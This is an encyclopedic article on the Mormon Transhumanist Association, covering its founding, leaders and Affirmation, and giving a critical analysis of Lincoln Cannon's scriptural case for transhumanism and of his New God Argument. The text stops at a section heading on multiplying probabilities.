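# The Mormon Transhumanist Association and Lincoln Cannon's Theology of Superintelligence

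## The association, its leaders and its beliefs

The Mormon Transhumanist Association is a nonprofit in Utah, founded in 2006. Its members believe that science and technology are among the means by which humans are to become like God. Most of them come from a Mormon background, and many belong to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest of the churches that trace their origins to Joseph Smith, the American prophet who published the Book of Mormon in 1830. The association is independent of that church. Much of the association's thinking comes from its first president, Lincoln Cannon, who devised the New God Argument, which leads from trust in a superhuman future to faith in God.

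### Transhumanism and Latter-day Saint doctrine

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Cannon (2013), in *Purpose of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*, defined it as the ethical use of technology to expand abilities "from the human to the posthuman". He began with the familiar examples of glasses, hearing aids, cochlear implants and even clothes. He argued that people have always enhanced themselves in such ways, and that controversy starts only when they ask how far the process should go. Because his definition covers only ethical uses, it excludes enhancements that harm people, so critics who object only to harmful enhancements are not disagreeing with him.

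The association calls religious transhumanism "transfigurism". The word comes from "transfiguration", a bodily change that follows an encounter with the divine, as in the biblical stories of Moses's shining face and of Christ on the mountain.

Several Latter-day Saint doctrines make it easier to combine Mormonism with transhumanism. Latter-day Saints believe that God has a body as tangible as a human being's, whereas most Christian theology describes God as immaterial. This teaching comes from the Doctrine and Covenants, their collection of modern revelations. They also believe that spirit is matter. The Mormon Transhumanist Association adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the universe runs on intelligible laws and not on "arbitrary divine fiat". Latter-day Saints also believe in eternal progression, which means that intelligent beings continue to grow in knowledge and capacity,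 even after death.

That growth can lead as far as theosis, in which human beings become as God. Latter-day Saints call its fulfilment exaltation. Lorenzo Snow, the church's fifth president, wrote in a couplet that God was once as man is now and that "as God now is, man may be." Other Christians, especially the Eastern Orthodox, also teach theosis, but they generally mean that people share in God's life while remaining created beings. The association takes the stronger view that people are literally God's children and can grow into beings of the same kind as God.

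These doctrines don't mention technology, but they matter to a transhumanist because they make the difference between humanity and God one of degree. If God has a body, works by laws and was once like human beings, then humans might eventually become like God through learning and building, which the more usual Christian view rules out.

The association's leaders apply the Latter-day Saint story of the Council in Heaven to AI. Latter-day Saints believe that before this life the spirits of all human beings met with God in this council, where Lucifer proposed to save everyone by compulsion. God instead chose the plan that Jesus supported, which preserved free agency and accepted that some people would fail.

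### Founding and constitution

Cannon told the website The Good Men Project that the founders had not heard of transhumanism when they began planning an organization. They wanted to take seriously the "works" in faith and works, and they came across transhumanism while researching what kind of body to create. The World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded in 1998, already had a declaration of principles that suited them, and they saw no need to write another.

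Cannon named all fourteen founders in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Annual Report and Pending Leadership Change* (2016). Two besides Cannon later became president, Chris Bradford and Carl Youngblood. Joseph West and Marcus Flinders are now the association's chief financial and chief legal officers. The others were Martin Wood, Leonard Reil, Gary Parker, Karl Hale, Cory Funk, Cameron Dayton, Brent Allsop, and Cherie and Andrew West. Twenty years after the founding, twelve of the fourteen still appear on the association's team page as officers, directors or advisors.

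Cannon (2017), in *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association*, dates the founding to 3 March 2006. The members adopted a constitution on 13 May, and in July they affiliated with the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. The affiliation lapsed in April 2010, resumed that October after a vote by the Humanity+ board, and continues today.

According to its constitution (2006), the Mormon Transhumanist Association exists to promote the Transhumanist Declaration, which it shares with secular transhumanists, and its own Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation. Supporters of the Declaration hope to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth. They also accept that misused technology could destroy most or all of what people value, and want heavy funding for work on such risks. They favour wide personal choice about enhancement and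 care about the well-being of all sentient creatures, including any future artificial minds.

Members have amended the constitution twice. On 29 February 2016 they expanded the Affirmation. On 5 December 2024 they allowed dues to vary with inflation and local economic conditions, and changed the governance rules with the stated aim of greater stability.

### The Affirmation

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006) now has six points. All members have agreed to support it, though the association lets them differ over what particular phrases mean. Members often share it aloud at the start of their meetings.

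1. Members are disciples of the gospel of Jesus Christ, which they understand as taking on the role of Christ in body and mind and becoming "compassionate creators". Belief in Jesus, or admiration for him, would fall short of this.
2. They regard that gospel as compatible with many other religions and philosophies, particularly those that call for strenuous effort towards exaltation. A Buddhist or a Catholic can therefore join without renouncing anything.
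3. They seek exaltation that is physical as well as spiritual, and they seek it for communities and environments as well as individuals. It has to follow the wills, desires and laws of those concerned, so long as these are not oppressive. A member who wanted to enhance people against their will would be in breach of this point.
4. They believe that scientific knowledge and technological power are "among the means ordained of God" for exaltation, including resurrection, immortality and the creation of new worlds. This is the centre of the Affirmation. The word "among" leaves room for grace and for religious ordinances, but a member cannot treat technology as irrelevant to salvation.
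5. They accept a duty to use science and technology wisely, to prepare for the risks of future advances, and to persuade others to do the same.
6. They practise their discipleship by offering friendship, by accepting truth from any source, and by sending relief, consolation and healing.

When Cannon read the Affirmation to the association's conference in 2013, it had only three points, now the third, fourth and fifth, and none of them mentions Jesus. The 2016 amendment thus seems to have turned a broadly theistic text about technology into an openly Christian one, which does not quite fit the membership. In a 2014 survey reported by The Good Men Project, 62 percent of members said they belonged to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and only 59 percent identified as theists. Members who do not share these beliefs can presumably stay because they are free to interpret the texts.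 Cannon told the same website that even broad support for the two texts was enough.

### Officers and directors

Cannon was president for the association's first ten years. He retired in early 2016, telling members that a new organization needs a precedent for changing its leaders and that the association was perhaps overdue for one. In March the board elected Bradford, an engineering executive at the genealogy company Ancestry, as president and chief executive, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Christopher Bradford elected new MTA President* (2016).

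Bradford soon split the two jobs. In November the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2016) announced that he had appointed Blaire Ostler, a director, as chief executive, with the board's unanimous approval. Ostler set out to make the group less white, less male and less dependent on an interest in philosophy. In January 2018 she stepped down, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2018) named Michaelann Bradley, a community organizer, as her successor.

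Bradford still held the presidency in early 2017, but it is unclear when he left or whether anyone served between him and Youngblood. By March 2020 Connie Packer was vice president. By April 2021 she and Youngblood formed the presidency, and Youngblood has been president and chief executive since. He is a software engineer who has worked on blockchain services at Amazon, and he also writes theological essays. In December 2025 he announced a new vice president, who also became chief operating officer. In *Steven Christiansen appointed Global Vice President & COO*, Youngblood thanked the outgoing Matt Gardner and credited Christiansen with raising attendance at the Provo chapter.

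A board of nine directors sits above the officers, sets strategy and appoints the presidency. Directors serve staggered three-year terms, so three seats come up each year. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's documents conflict on who elects the directors. According to *Meet Our Team*, voting members elect them every April. Under the constitution as amended in 2024, voting members elect only three of the nine, one each year, and the board elects the other six. The constitution is the governing text. If the association follows it, the board now elects most of its own members, which may be what the drafters meant by stability.

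The association does not appear to have announced a result for April 2026. Its news archive, where Youngblood's *Reflections on a Pivotal Year* heads the list, has results for 2024 and 2025 and nothing later. The board as it stood in June 2026 allows a partial reconstruction:

- Caleb Jones and Dan Moore won seats in 2024, as Youngblood and Gardner (2024) reported in *2024 Director Election Results*.
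- Bradford, Joseph West and Christiansen won theirs a year later, according to Youngblood and Gardner (2025), in *2025 Director Election Results*.
- The remaining directors are Youngblood, Gardner, Kai Micah Mills and Screven Usi. Three of these four most likely hold the seats that came up in 2026. The fourth would have replaced N'guessan Kouassi, a director from the 2024 election who is no longer on the board.

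Cannon left the board in 2021 after fifteen years. Youngblood (2021), in *Lincoln Cannon to head Board of Advisors*, asked him to organize a new body of former directors, who have no formal legal authority beyond their votes as voting members. The association's team page still listed him as head of the advisors in June 2026, but his influence now comes from his writing. Some out-of-date biographies, such as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Lincoln Cannon, MBA*, still call him a board member of the association.

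### Cannon's other work

Cannon earned a philosophy degree in 1998 and an MBA in 2003, both from Brigham Young University, which the church owns. He made his career in software. He presented the New God Argument in August 2008 at a symposium of *Sunstone*, an independent Mormon magazine. He has since published academic essays on religious transhumanism, including "Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism", whose title is its thesis.

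He also helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association and sits on its board. That group draws on the common Christian tradition to argue for the religious use of technology, without the specifically Latter-day Saint doctrines.

Cannon is chief executive of Thrivous, a company that sells nootropics (supplements meant to sharpen thinking) and geroprotectors (meant to slow ageing). Thrivous sponsors his website, which offers readers of his essays a discount code, SUPERHUMAN. He therefore has a commercial interest in public demand for enhancement, though this has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound.

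### Members and activities

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *About Us*, a page current to about August 2026, gives the membership as 1,268. Cannon's history lists 29 members at the end of 2006, 104 in 2010 and 631 in 2016, and Packer (2020) counted 954 in *Update on the status of the MTA*. Membership has grown steadily, but the total overstates the active core because a basic member only has to support the two texts. Voting members pay dues, and in January 2018 there were 51 of them among 728 members, a record at the time.

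Members of the association meet monthly, in Provo, Utah, and online, to hear a speaker and debate. The annual conference includes outside speakers. In October 2025 they included the neuroscientist Michael Ferguson, who studies the brain in religious experience, and Randal Koene, who works on whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a mind by copying how a brain works. The association also makes podcasts and has funded several hundred small loans through the lending site Kiva. Its volunteer projects include a Mormon modification of the computer game *Civilization* and Project Lazarus, which aims to preserve the memory of the dead through genealogy, genomics and cryonics (the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival).

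The association's newest area of expansion is Africa, where it has chapters in Nairobi, Yaoundé and Kampala. In November 2025 its leaders spoke in Abidjan at TransVision, an international transhumanist conference that was being held in Africa for the first time.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has no official position on transhumanism or on the association. Its leaders have asked members to use the church's full name in place of "Mormon", but the association keeps the word because the word refers to the wider religious tradition rather than to one institution. Cannon told The Good Men Project around 2017 that he knew of no member whom the church had disciplined for transhumanist beliefs. In November 2025 Youngblood spoke on intelligence in Latter-day Saint scripture at a conference in the Church Office Building in Salt Lake City, where one of the church's apostles also spoke.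 In the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *MTA Year-End Report* (2025), he called the invitation a landmark and a sign of growing recognition for the association's questions. The church has not endorsed the association's views.

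## Does Mormon scripture require transhumanism?

Cannon believes that Mormonism commands transhumanism, so that "one cannot be a Mormon without being a Transhumanist", at least implicitly. He supported this with a short deductive argument from scripture in *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015) and repeated the argument in *Mormon Transhumanism*, a revised version published as a book chapter in 2022.

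### The argument

Cannon starts from four premises and cites scripture for each.

1. **God commands people to use ordained means to take part in God's work.** In the Book of Mormon, Nephi trusts that God prepares a way for people to do what he commands (1 Nephi 3:7). Captain Moroni, a general, rebukes his government for expecting God's help while it neglects the means God has already provided (Alma 60). In the Doctrine and Covenants (D&C), God tells believers to take up good causes without waiting for specific commands (D&C 58:27–28).
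2. **Science and technology are among those means.** God commands Nephi to build a ship (1 Nephi 17) and gives his family a compass, the Liahona (Alma 37). He tells the early Latter-day Saints to study everything from astronomy to politics (D&C 88:78–79). He also promises them knowledge that Cannon takes to include all the physical laws of the world (D&C 121:26–33).
3. **God's work is to help each other attain godhood.** Jesus commands his hearers to be perfect like God (3 Nephi 12:48). God promises to make the faithful equal to him in power (D&C 76), and describes his work as bringing about human immortality and eternal life (Moses 1:39).
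4. **An essential attribute of godhood is a glorified immortal body.** A prophet sees that God is embodied (Ether 3), and Joseph Smith teaches that God's body is as tangible as a human one (D&C 130:22). Cannon also cites D&C 76:70 and 93:33–36.

Cannon deduces from the first two premises that God commands people to use science and technology in God's work. With the third, he deduces that people must use these tools to help each other attain godhood, and with the fourth, a glorified immortal body. He writes that all three deductions are "necessarily true if the premises are true."

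### Whether the conclusion follows

The argument fails at its first deduction, which works only if God commands people to use *every* ordained means. If he commands them to use ordained means in general, they could obey by preaching and performing ordinances, without using technology.

The last step has a bigger gap, because a means to a whole need not be a means to each of its parts. Suppose a university tells its students to use the library to earn their degrees, and also requires them to pass a swimming test to graduate. They don't have to use the library to learn to swim. Similarly, God could command people to use printing and medicine to help each other towards godhood, and still supply the immortal bodies himself. The conclusion would then be false even though all four premises were true.

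Cannon could complete the argument by adding the premise that technology is an ordained means to an immortal body in particular. The association's Affirmation contains almost exactly this claim, but members cannot use their own statement of belief to prove what scripture requires. The verses cited for the second premise don't support the added premise either. They concern a ship, a compass, a course of study and a promise of knowledge, and none presents technology as a way to immortality.

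### The Interpreter critique

Gregory L. Smith, a Canadian family doctor, critiqued Cannon's article at length in *What is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2018). The critique ran in the journal of the Interpreter Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes work on Latter-day Saint scripture, and Smith was on the journal's board. Daniel Peterson of the foundation wrote in a Patheos post, also titled *What is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2018), that he had meant to pair the critique with an article by a president of the association, who became too busy to write one.

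Gregory Smith first objects to how Cannon uses scripture. Captain Moroni was talking about deliverance from an enemy army, but Cannon paraphrases him as teaching that God will not "save" people who neglect the means provided, which makes a remark about war sound like one about salvation. The instruction to take up good causes supports Cannon's argument only if transhumanism is a good cause, which is the point in dispute. The Liahona appeared ready-made outside the family's tent and worked only while they had faith. God wanted the early Saints to study so that they would preach better, and the knowledge he promised them was to come through the Holy Ghost.

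Most of this is fair, but Gregory Smith goes too far in his argument about Nephi's ship. Because Nephi built it as God showed him and "not after the manner of men", Smith concludes that Nephi used no human-directed technology at all. In the verses Cannon cites, God tells Nephi where to find ore, and Nephi then makes a bellows, smelts the ore and makes his own tools. That looks a lot like technology serving as a means in God's work. The real difference from research on ageing is that God explicitly commanded Nephi to build a ship, while nobody in scripture is commanded to do such research.

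He also asks *which* technologies God has ordained. Poison and nuclear weapons are technologies too. A device that stopped people from sinning would serve a good end, but it would destroy the moral agency that Latter-day Saints believe God protects. Christopher Bradford, then the association's president, answered a similar complaint in the comments under the article by pointing out that the Transhumanist Declaration itself includes a warning about the misuse of technology. This shows that transhumanists aren't indiscriminate, but if God has ordained only some technologies, Cannon still has to show that the ones transhumanists care about are among them.

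Gregory Smith says that none of the four premises reflects Latter-day Saint doctrine, yet he accepts the fourth in a footnote and hardly disputes the third. He even accepts the second deduction in an everyday sense, since apostles travel by air and the church prints scriptures and governs by video conference. He writes that few Latter-day Saints would find such uses of technology remarkable. This concession probably weakens Cannon's case more than the disputes over verses do, because it allows believers to use technology to help each other towards godhood without anyone engineering a resurrection. If the mandate requires only that, nearly every Latter-day Saint already obeys it, and it has little to do with what most people mean by transhumanism.

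Gregory Smith's deeper objection concerns the human role in a fallen world. Transhumanists think people have always changed human nature with their tools. Smith replies that scripture locates the basic human problem in the will, which a better memory would not fix. King Benjamin, in the Book of Mormon, teaches that "the natural man is an enemy to God" until he yields to the Holy Spirit and becomes a saint through Christ's atonement. Smith also argues that learning has not made people good, citing the private lives of Rousseau, Tolstoy and Bertrand Russell. He adds that if God's work depends on advanced technology, the ancient Israelites could do almost nothing towards it, whereas people in any century can repent.

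Cannon does not expect machines to make people good, which is the view this objection would defeat. In *Exploring the Mormon Mandate to Transhumanism*, updated in January 2026, Cannon (2015) argues that progress ends if people use its products mainly to destroy, and that only pervasive compassion can sustain progress as power grows and spreads. He says much less about repentance and ordinances than Gregory Smith would like, but his premises don't exclude either.

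The remaining charges are about doctrine. Cannon holds that Mormonism is consistent with some versions of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because Joseph Smith taught that all spirit is matter. Gregory Smith points to the rest of that passage (D&C 131:7–8), in which spirit is "more fine or pure" and people can see it only once their bodies are purified. He infers that scientists can't measure spirit, so they can't copy a mind into a computer. Nor could they revive a frozen body whose spirit had left it. If he is right, several of Cannon's imagined futures are impossible. The mandate argument would still hold, because its premises don't involve uploading or freezing anybody, and doctors could slow ageing without measuring spirit.

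He also corrects Cannon's account of the Council in Heaven, in which God's children present two plans. Church leaders, including the apostle Neal A. Maxwell, have taught that there was only one plan, God's own.

Gregory Smith was most troubled by a line about spiritual experiences becoming "easily reproducible and malleable" in the future. Latter-day Saints believe that in such experiences another being really communicates with them. Smith writes that scientists might stimulate his brain so that he seemed to hear a friend on the telephone, but it would not be a conversation. Cannon could accept the comparison, since the possibility of faking a call doesn't show that all calls are fake. In the 2022 chapter, Cannon dropped "easily reproducible" but kept "malleable", and he left the four premises and their scriptures unchanged. The critique may not have prompted the revision, since many of the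 chapter's footnotes have dates from 2016.

### Cannon's reply, and the association on grace and hubris

Cannon replied to the article in a two-sentence comment, calling it a mischaracterization and telling people to read the original paper. Another commenter asked him to explain, but he did not do so there. *Criticisms*, his list of answers to critics, does not address Gregory Smith either. His essay on the Mormon mandate comes closest to a full defence, because it answers a friend who had raised many of the same worries.

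One of the friend's worries concerned grace, the unearned help of God. The friend had seen blessings heal people when medicine failed, and thought that human effort should not displace God. Cannon answered that the possibility of science and technology is itself grace, and that people who ignore what God has already given them have no reason to expect more. The Mormon Transhumanist Association takes the same position. Its leaders write that people depend on grace for everything, including the universe and Christ's sacrifice, and that grace makes human participation possible. They also claim that "all grace is work, and all moral work is grace." This is harmless if it means that God's grace takes the form of God's labour, but if it means that people must work for whatever they receive, it contradicts the association's own description of resurrection as unearned.

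The association responds to the accusation of hubris by arguing that it is arrogant to believe present-day humans are the end of God's creation. Its leaders add that refusing to use tools that could heal the sick is an abdication of responsibility, not humility. They also quote Joseph Smith's teaching that people can rightly keep power only through persuasion, gentleness and love (D&C 121:41–42).

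Theodore Brandley, commenting on Gregory Smith's article, raised a more specific difficulty. In Genesis, God posts cherubim to keep Adam away from the tree of life. Latter-day Saints understand this as preventing Adam from living for ever in his sins, so here God blocks a short cut to immortality. A Mormon transhumanist can answer that God was setting a moral condition and not a permanent ban. That reading seems reasonable, but it means that a technology for living for ever would not be good in itself, and that God's approval would depend on the people who used it.

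### A hard case: resurrection

Resurrection is the best test of the premise missing from Cannon's argument. Scripture comes close to requiring transhumanism if people are to raise the dead themselves with technology, but a mandate that leaves all of this to Christ would lack its most distinctive task.

Gregory Smith calls immortality "a done deal". He cites Alma's teaching that there is an appointed time when everyone will rise, and that the power of Christ's resurrection restores soul to body (Alma 40:4 and 41:2). He also cites Matthew 27:52–53, in which many dead saints left their graves after Christ rose. God did not have to wait for human engineers to raise them. On this view, everyone will receive immortality whatever they choose, so people should put their effort into exaltation, which does depend on their choices.

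Cannon agrees that everyone will be resurrected but denies that Jesus must do all the work. He compares it to preaching: Latter-day Saints believe that everyone will hear the gospel, and they still send missionaries. He relies on these texts and teachings:

- Jesus tells his disciples to raise the dead (Matthew 10:8) and promises that believers will do greater works than his (John 14:12).
- Joseph Smith, in his last general conference address, described resurrection as part of the progression to godhood. Cannon thinks this makes more sense if he meant raising others as well as being raised.
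- Brigham Young, the church's second president, taught that another person would resurrect each of us and that we would then resurrect others, under God's direction.

Living Latter-day Saints also undergo baptism in their temples on behalf of the dead. They don't think this replaces Christ's redemption, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association describes resurrection in the same way, as Christ's gift that people help to deliver.

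Cannon has the stronger argument on this point. A guaranteed outcome can still involve human work, and Brigham Young's teaching is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have no part in it. The verse from Matthew 10 is weaker evidence, since Christians usually distinguish bringing someone back to mortal life, as Jesus did with Lazarus, from resurrection to immortality.

But none of these sources mentions technology. The work that Brigham Young described is an ordinance, a sacred rite, and by Cannon's account people will perform it only after the living have become immortal. To connect this rite to technology, Cannon relies on another Mormon teaching, that miracles are natural events which people can't yet explain. He expects that "our rituals increasingly become realizations." A Latter-day Saint may well believe this, but it is an interpretation of the texts, and someone who rejects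 it hasn't disobeyed any command in them. On the evidence Cannon gives, Mormon scripture permits transhumanism but doesn't require it, though parts of the tradition encourage it.

### How outside scholars classify the movement

Gregory Smith concluded that Cannon had given transhumanism "a thin skin of Mormon-like terms". He also wondered how an organization could be Mormon when so many members in the 2014 survey did not affirm that God exists, though he noted that only about 14 percent of members had responded.

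In his 2022 book *Machines for Making Gods*, the anthropologist Jon Bialecki, who is not a Mormon, connects the hopes of the association's members to a nineteenth-century Mormon habit of religious speculation. Members take old expectations, such as the resurrection of the dead and the creation of worlds, and imagine them as technologies of the near future. Bialecki's method was participant observation, in which a researcher spends long periods taking part in a group's life. He was presenting on the subject by 2014, in *Cosmology and transhumanism, Mormons and utopia*, and later gave the association a preliminary account of his findings.

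In Scholars & Saints' *Mormon Transhumanism*, a podcast interview from before the book came out, he described many members as devout and others as at odds with the church over sexuality, its record on race or its account of its own history. He considered their deep interest in resurrecting the dead distinctive of the movement. He also thought that Mormon materialism and the idea of miracles as technical work made Mormonism and transhumanism easier to combine. He regarded secular and Mormon transhumanism as varieties of the same thing, rather than treating the Mormon kind as a copy of the secular one. This counts against the "thin skin" charge, although an ethnographer can show only that members draw on Mormon tradition, not that they interpret it correctly.

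Scholars have also argued about whether transhumanism in general is a religion. Horváth and Lovász (2026), in the *Zygon* article *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, argue that it can function as one to the extent that it gives people experiences of something beyond the human. They borrow their test from the philosopher William James, who looked for religion in personal experience more than in doctrine. James gave four marks of a mystical experience: it is hard to put into words, it seems to reveal knowledge, it doesn't last, and the person feels in the grip of a higher power.

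Horváth and Lovász did no interviews of their own, and their main evidence about Mormon transhumanists is two passages from Bialecki's book. In one, Cannon promises that people will meet their dead again. In the other, a member recalls complications in childbirth and her gratitude to the machines that saved her and her son. Horváth and Lovász find "all the hallmarks" of Jamesian religious experience in these passages. That reading is generous, because the childbirth story includes gratitude and a feeling of dependence, but the mother describes the experience quite clearly and doesn't report any hidden knowledge. Boris Rähme, whose opposing view they discuss, classifies transhumanism as a secular ideology because most transhumanists don't appeal to anything supernatural.

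That dispute matters more for secular transhumanists than for the association, most of whose members already come from a religious tradition. Horváth and Lovász also misdescribe that tradition when they write that Mormon transhumanists see God as the creative process of the universe as a whole, because Cannon's fourth premise depends on a God who has a body.

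## The New God Argument, premise by premise

Cannon's argument from scripture has no force for people outside Mormonism, but he devised the New God Argument for people who may accept no scripture. *The New God Argument Begins* (Cannon, 2008) contains a transcript of the first presentation, in which he and his colleagues aimed the argument at secular atheists and mostly limited religious language to the titles of its parts. Cannon claims that people who trust in a superhuman future for humanity should, to be consistent, also trust in a creator that may qualify as God, but he doesn't claim to prove that God exists.

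### The argument in its current form

Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, set out the latest version on 8 July 2026. It has five assumptions and three deductions, which in paraphrase are:

1. Courage Assumption: humanity will probably not die out before it becomes a superhuman civilization.
2. Alignment Argument (an assumption, despite its name): either humanity will probably die out first, or it will probably centralize power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than people are now.
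3. Decentralization Assumption: once superhuman, humanity will probably decentralize power.
4. Compassion Conclusion: superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than people are now.
5. Generalized Simulation Argument (also an assumption): either humanity will probably die out first, or it will probably not create many worlds that copy its evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
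6. Fecundity Assumption: once superhuman, humanity will probably create many such worlds.
7. Creation Conclusion: a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
8. God Conclusion: the Compassion Conclusion and the Creation Conclusion are both true.

Cannon reaches his conclusions by elimination. For compassion, he starts with three options, which are extinction, compassion and a singleton (a single power that controls a whole civilization at the highest level). The Courage Assumption rules out extinction, because humanity can't be both likely and unlikely to die out. The Decentralization Assumption rules out a singleton in the same way, leaving compassion. For creation, the options are extinction, abstinence (humanity could make worlds but doesn't make many) and creation. The Courage Assumption again rules out extinction, and the Fecundity Assumption rules out abstinence, leaving creation.

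The God of this argument is a natural being that advanced from something lower. The presenters in 2008 said some people would call them as atheistic as Richard Dawkins about an all-powerful creator who makes everything from nothing. They quoted Dawkins's view that godlike aliens would differ from gods because they would have evolved. They replied that Mormons believe God also "didn't start that way."

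### What the Courage Assumption can support

Cannon admits that the Courage Assumption may be false. He thinks people have practical and moral reasons to trust it anyway, since their trust may help make it true. The example given in 2008 was an asteroid on course to destroy all life in five years. Most people would start planning to deflect it without first working out whether they were likely to succeed.

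This is a good reason to work for humanity's survival, but a poor one for believing in a creator. Trust can affect the future because people act on it, but it can't affect whether someone created our world long ago. A patient may sensibly assume she will recover, because the assumption keeps her doing her exercises, and still write a will. Likewise, someone can adopt the Courage Assumption for its good effects without accepting everything that would follow if it were true. To support belief in a creator, Cannon needs evidence that humanity is likely to survive.

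### The debt to Bostrom

The Creation Argument comes from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom reasoned that advanced civilizations might run detailed computer simulations of their ancestors, with conscious people in them. If many civilizations did this, simulated people would vastly outnumber everyone else. So either almost no civilizations run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) says Bostrom's argument played an important part in his own return from "closet atheism" to belief.

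A simplified formula gives the share of people who live in simulations:

simulated share = fN / (fN + 1)

Here f is the fraction of civilizations that reach the necessary stage, and N is the average number of ancestor simulations each of those civilizations runs. If f is 0.01 and N is 1,000, one of every hundred civilizations reaches the stage and runs 1,000 simulations. That makes 1,000 simulated histories and 100 original ones, so about 91 percent of people are simulated. If only one civilization in 10,000 reached the stage, the share would fall to about 9 percent.

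The formula depends on several assumptions:

- A simulated history contains about as many people as an original one.
- Simulated people are conscious and have experiences like ours. If they aren't conscious, then we can't be among them, however large N is.
- Each of us should reason as if picked at random from all the people with such experiences.

Nobody knows the value of f or N. The argument is stronger the larger N is, and N could be enormous because computers can run the same kind of program many times.

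In 2008 Cannon generalized the argument from simulation to any way of making worlds, including terraforming (making a planet habitable) and "cosmoforming", its equivalent for a cosmos. The general version doesn't assume that computers can produce consciousness. But Cannon said that people should discard any variant that contradicts the evidence, and a recently terraformed Earth is hard to reconcile with the fossil record. Making planets would also be much harder than copying software, so N would probably be far smaller. In practice the Creation Argument still relies largely on simulation.

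Bostrom has since argued that humanity probably exists within a "cosmic host" of powerful superintelligences. Cannon calls this host God, but the two ideas overlap only partly. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* includes superintelligences that humans create in the future among the host's possible members, and these would come too late to have made our world.

### How the case for compassion changed

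Cannon and Joseph West formulated the first version of the argument in 2008. According to Cannon's *Evolution of the New God Argument* (2019), Chris Bradford helped them finish it the evening before they presented it to about 50 people. This version had six parts, including the Faith Position, which was the forerunner of the Courage Assumption, and a Creation Argument much like the current one.

The Angel Argument began from the lack of any sign of advanced civilizations among so many stars. This might mean that life rarely begins, or that civilizations like ours usually die out before they advance. If life turns out to be common, people who trust in humanity's survival should conclude that advanced civilizations are probably common too, and that we have failed to recognize them. Cannon (2014) removed this part in *New God Argument Version 3.0* because the Creation Argument already led to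 superhuman beings.

The other three parts were Charity Arguments, each with its own reason to expect benevolence:

- From angels: an advanced civilization within reach could have stopped our progress, so it must be at least benevolent enough to have left us alone.
- From faith: weapons improve faster than defences, so only civilizations that also become more benevolent survive.
- From creation: creators would realize that they probably have a creator too, and would treat their creations as they hope their own creator will treat them.

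Cannon has rewritten this part of the argument more than any other.

| Version | Main reason to expect compassion |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2008) | The three Charity Arguments |
| 2.0 (published 2012) | Destructive capacity grows faster than defensive capacity |
| 3.0 (2014) | Creators connect experientially with their creations |
| 3.1 (2015) | Superhuman beings have more destructive capacity than humans |
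| 3.2 and 3.3 | Their destructive capacity is also more decentralized |
| 3.4 (2019) | Their power of every kind is more decentralized |
| 4.0 (2026) | They decentralize power and avoid a singleton |

Cannon describes the old formulations as weaker special cases of the new one. That is hard to accept for version 3.0, since a creator who shares its creatures' experiences might be compassionate even if it held all the power. The revisions also removed the Charity Arguments from angels and from creation. Those arguments were useful because they dealt with how powerful beings treat weaker ones, which is what people in a created world would most want to know.

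### Wójtowicz's objections

Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher at the University of Silesia in Poland, examined the version of the argument in Cannon's 2022 book chapter. In *Lincoln Cannon’s Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (Wójtowicz, 2025), he found the logic correct on one condition and raised several objections to the content. Cannon replied in May 2025 in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* (Cannon, 2025).

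The condition is that "probably" must mean a probability above 50 percent. Wójtowicz cites a survey in which most people took the word to mean 75 to 80 percent, but the answers ranged from 45 to 85. If 45 percent is enough, an event and its opposite can both be probable, and the eliminations fail. Cannon accepts the condition, which is a small concession. It matters slightly more now than in 2022, when he assumed outright that humanity would survive. In version 4.0 he assumes only that it probably will, so the elimination of extinction needs the condition too.

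Wójtowicz also reads "either … or" as meaning that exactly one option is true. Cannon replies that several may be, and he is right that the elimination works on both readings. His looser reading even allows for a compassionate singleton.

Cannon argues that people's decentralized capacity for destruction will keep growing, so humanity will stagnate or destroy itself unless it becomes more compassionate. Wójtowicz finds this reasoning "hardly convincing". He asks whom superhuman beings would feel compassion for, and what compassion would mean among beings who no longer suffer.

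This objection succeeds. People can refrain from using terrible weapons because they fear retaliation, or because the police stop them. Cannon had also cited records suggesting that violence fell and civil liberties improved as governments became more powerful. If stronger governments caused the improvement, that is evidence for centralizing power. In his reply, Cannon agreed that "compassion" needed more elaboration and proposed describing it in terms of observable behaviour. Version 4.0, which appeared fourteen months later, does not define compassion. Cannon says only that superhuman cooperation would be practically indistinguishable from it.

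Wójtowicz objects that the survival assumption is also vague, since even a small gain in intelligence might count as superhuman. The 2008 presenters had granted that curing cancer or ending hunger might be enough. A standard that low makes the Courage Assumption easier to believe but the Fecundity Assumption much harder, because a civilization that has cured cancer may be far from able to create worlds.

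Wójtowicz's most striking charge is that Cannon contradicts himself by assuming that superhumanity will come from humanity and then concluding that humanity came from superhumanity. Both can be true if the creators descended from a different, earlier humanity, just as every mother is also somebody's daughter. Cannon gives this answer and calls it "generational recursion".

The wording of version 4.0 removes the contradiction. Cannon used to write that "superhumanity" created our world, as though there were only one. He now writes that "a superhuman civilization" did, which can be different from the one humanity will become. He doesn't state that the creators had human ancestors, though the analogy with humanity's future suggests it. The chain of creators may also have a beginning. In the formula, the 1 in the denominator stands for an original history that nobody simulated. People in that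 history could follow Cannon's reasoning and wrongly conclude that they had a creator.

Finally, Wójtowicz argues that the reasoning is circular because Cannon accepts superhumanity, and therefore God, in his first assumption. This is a mistake. Cannon assumes that superhuman beings will exist in the future and concludes that others existed before us. He needs the rest of the Creation Argument to reach that conclusion.

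### Multiplying the probabilities

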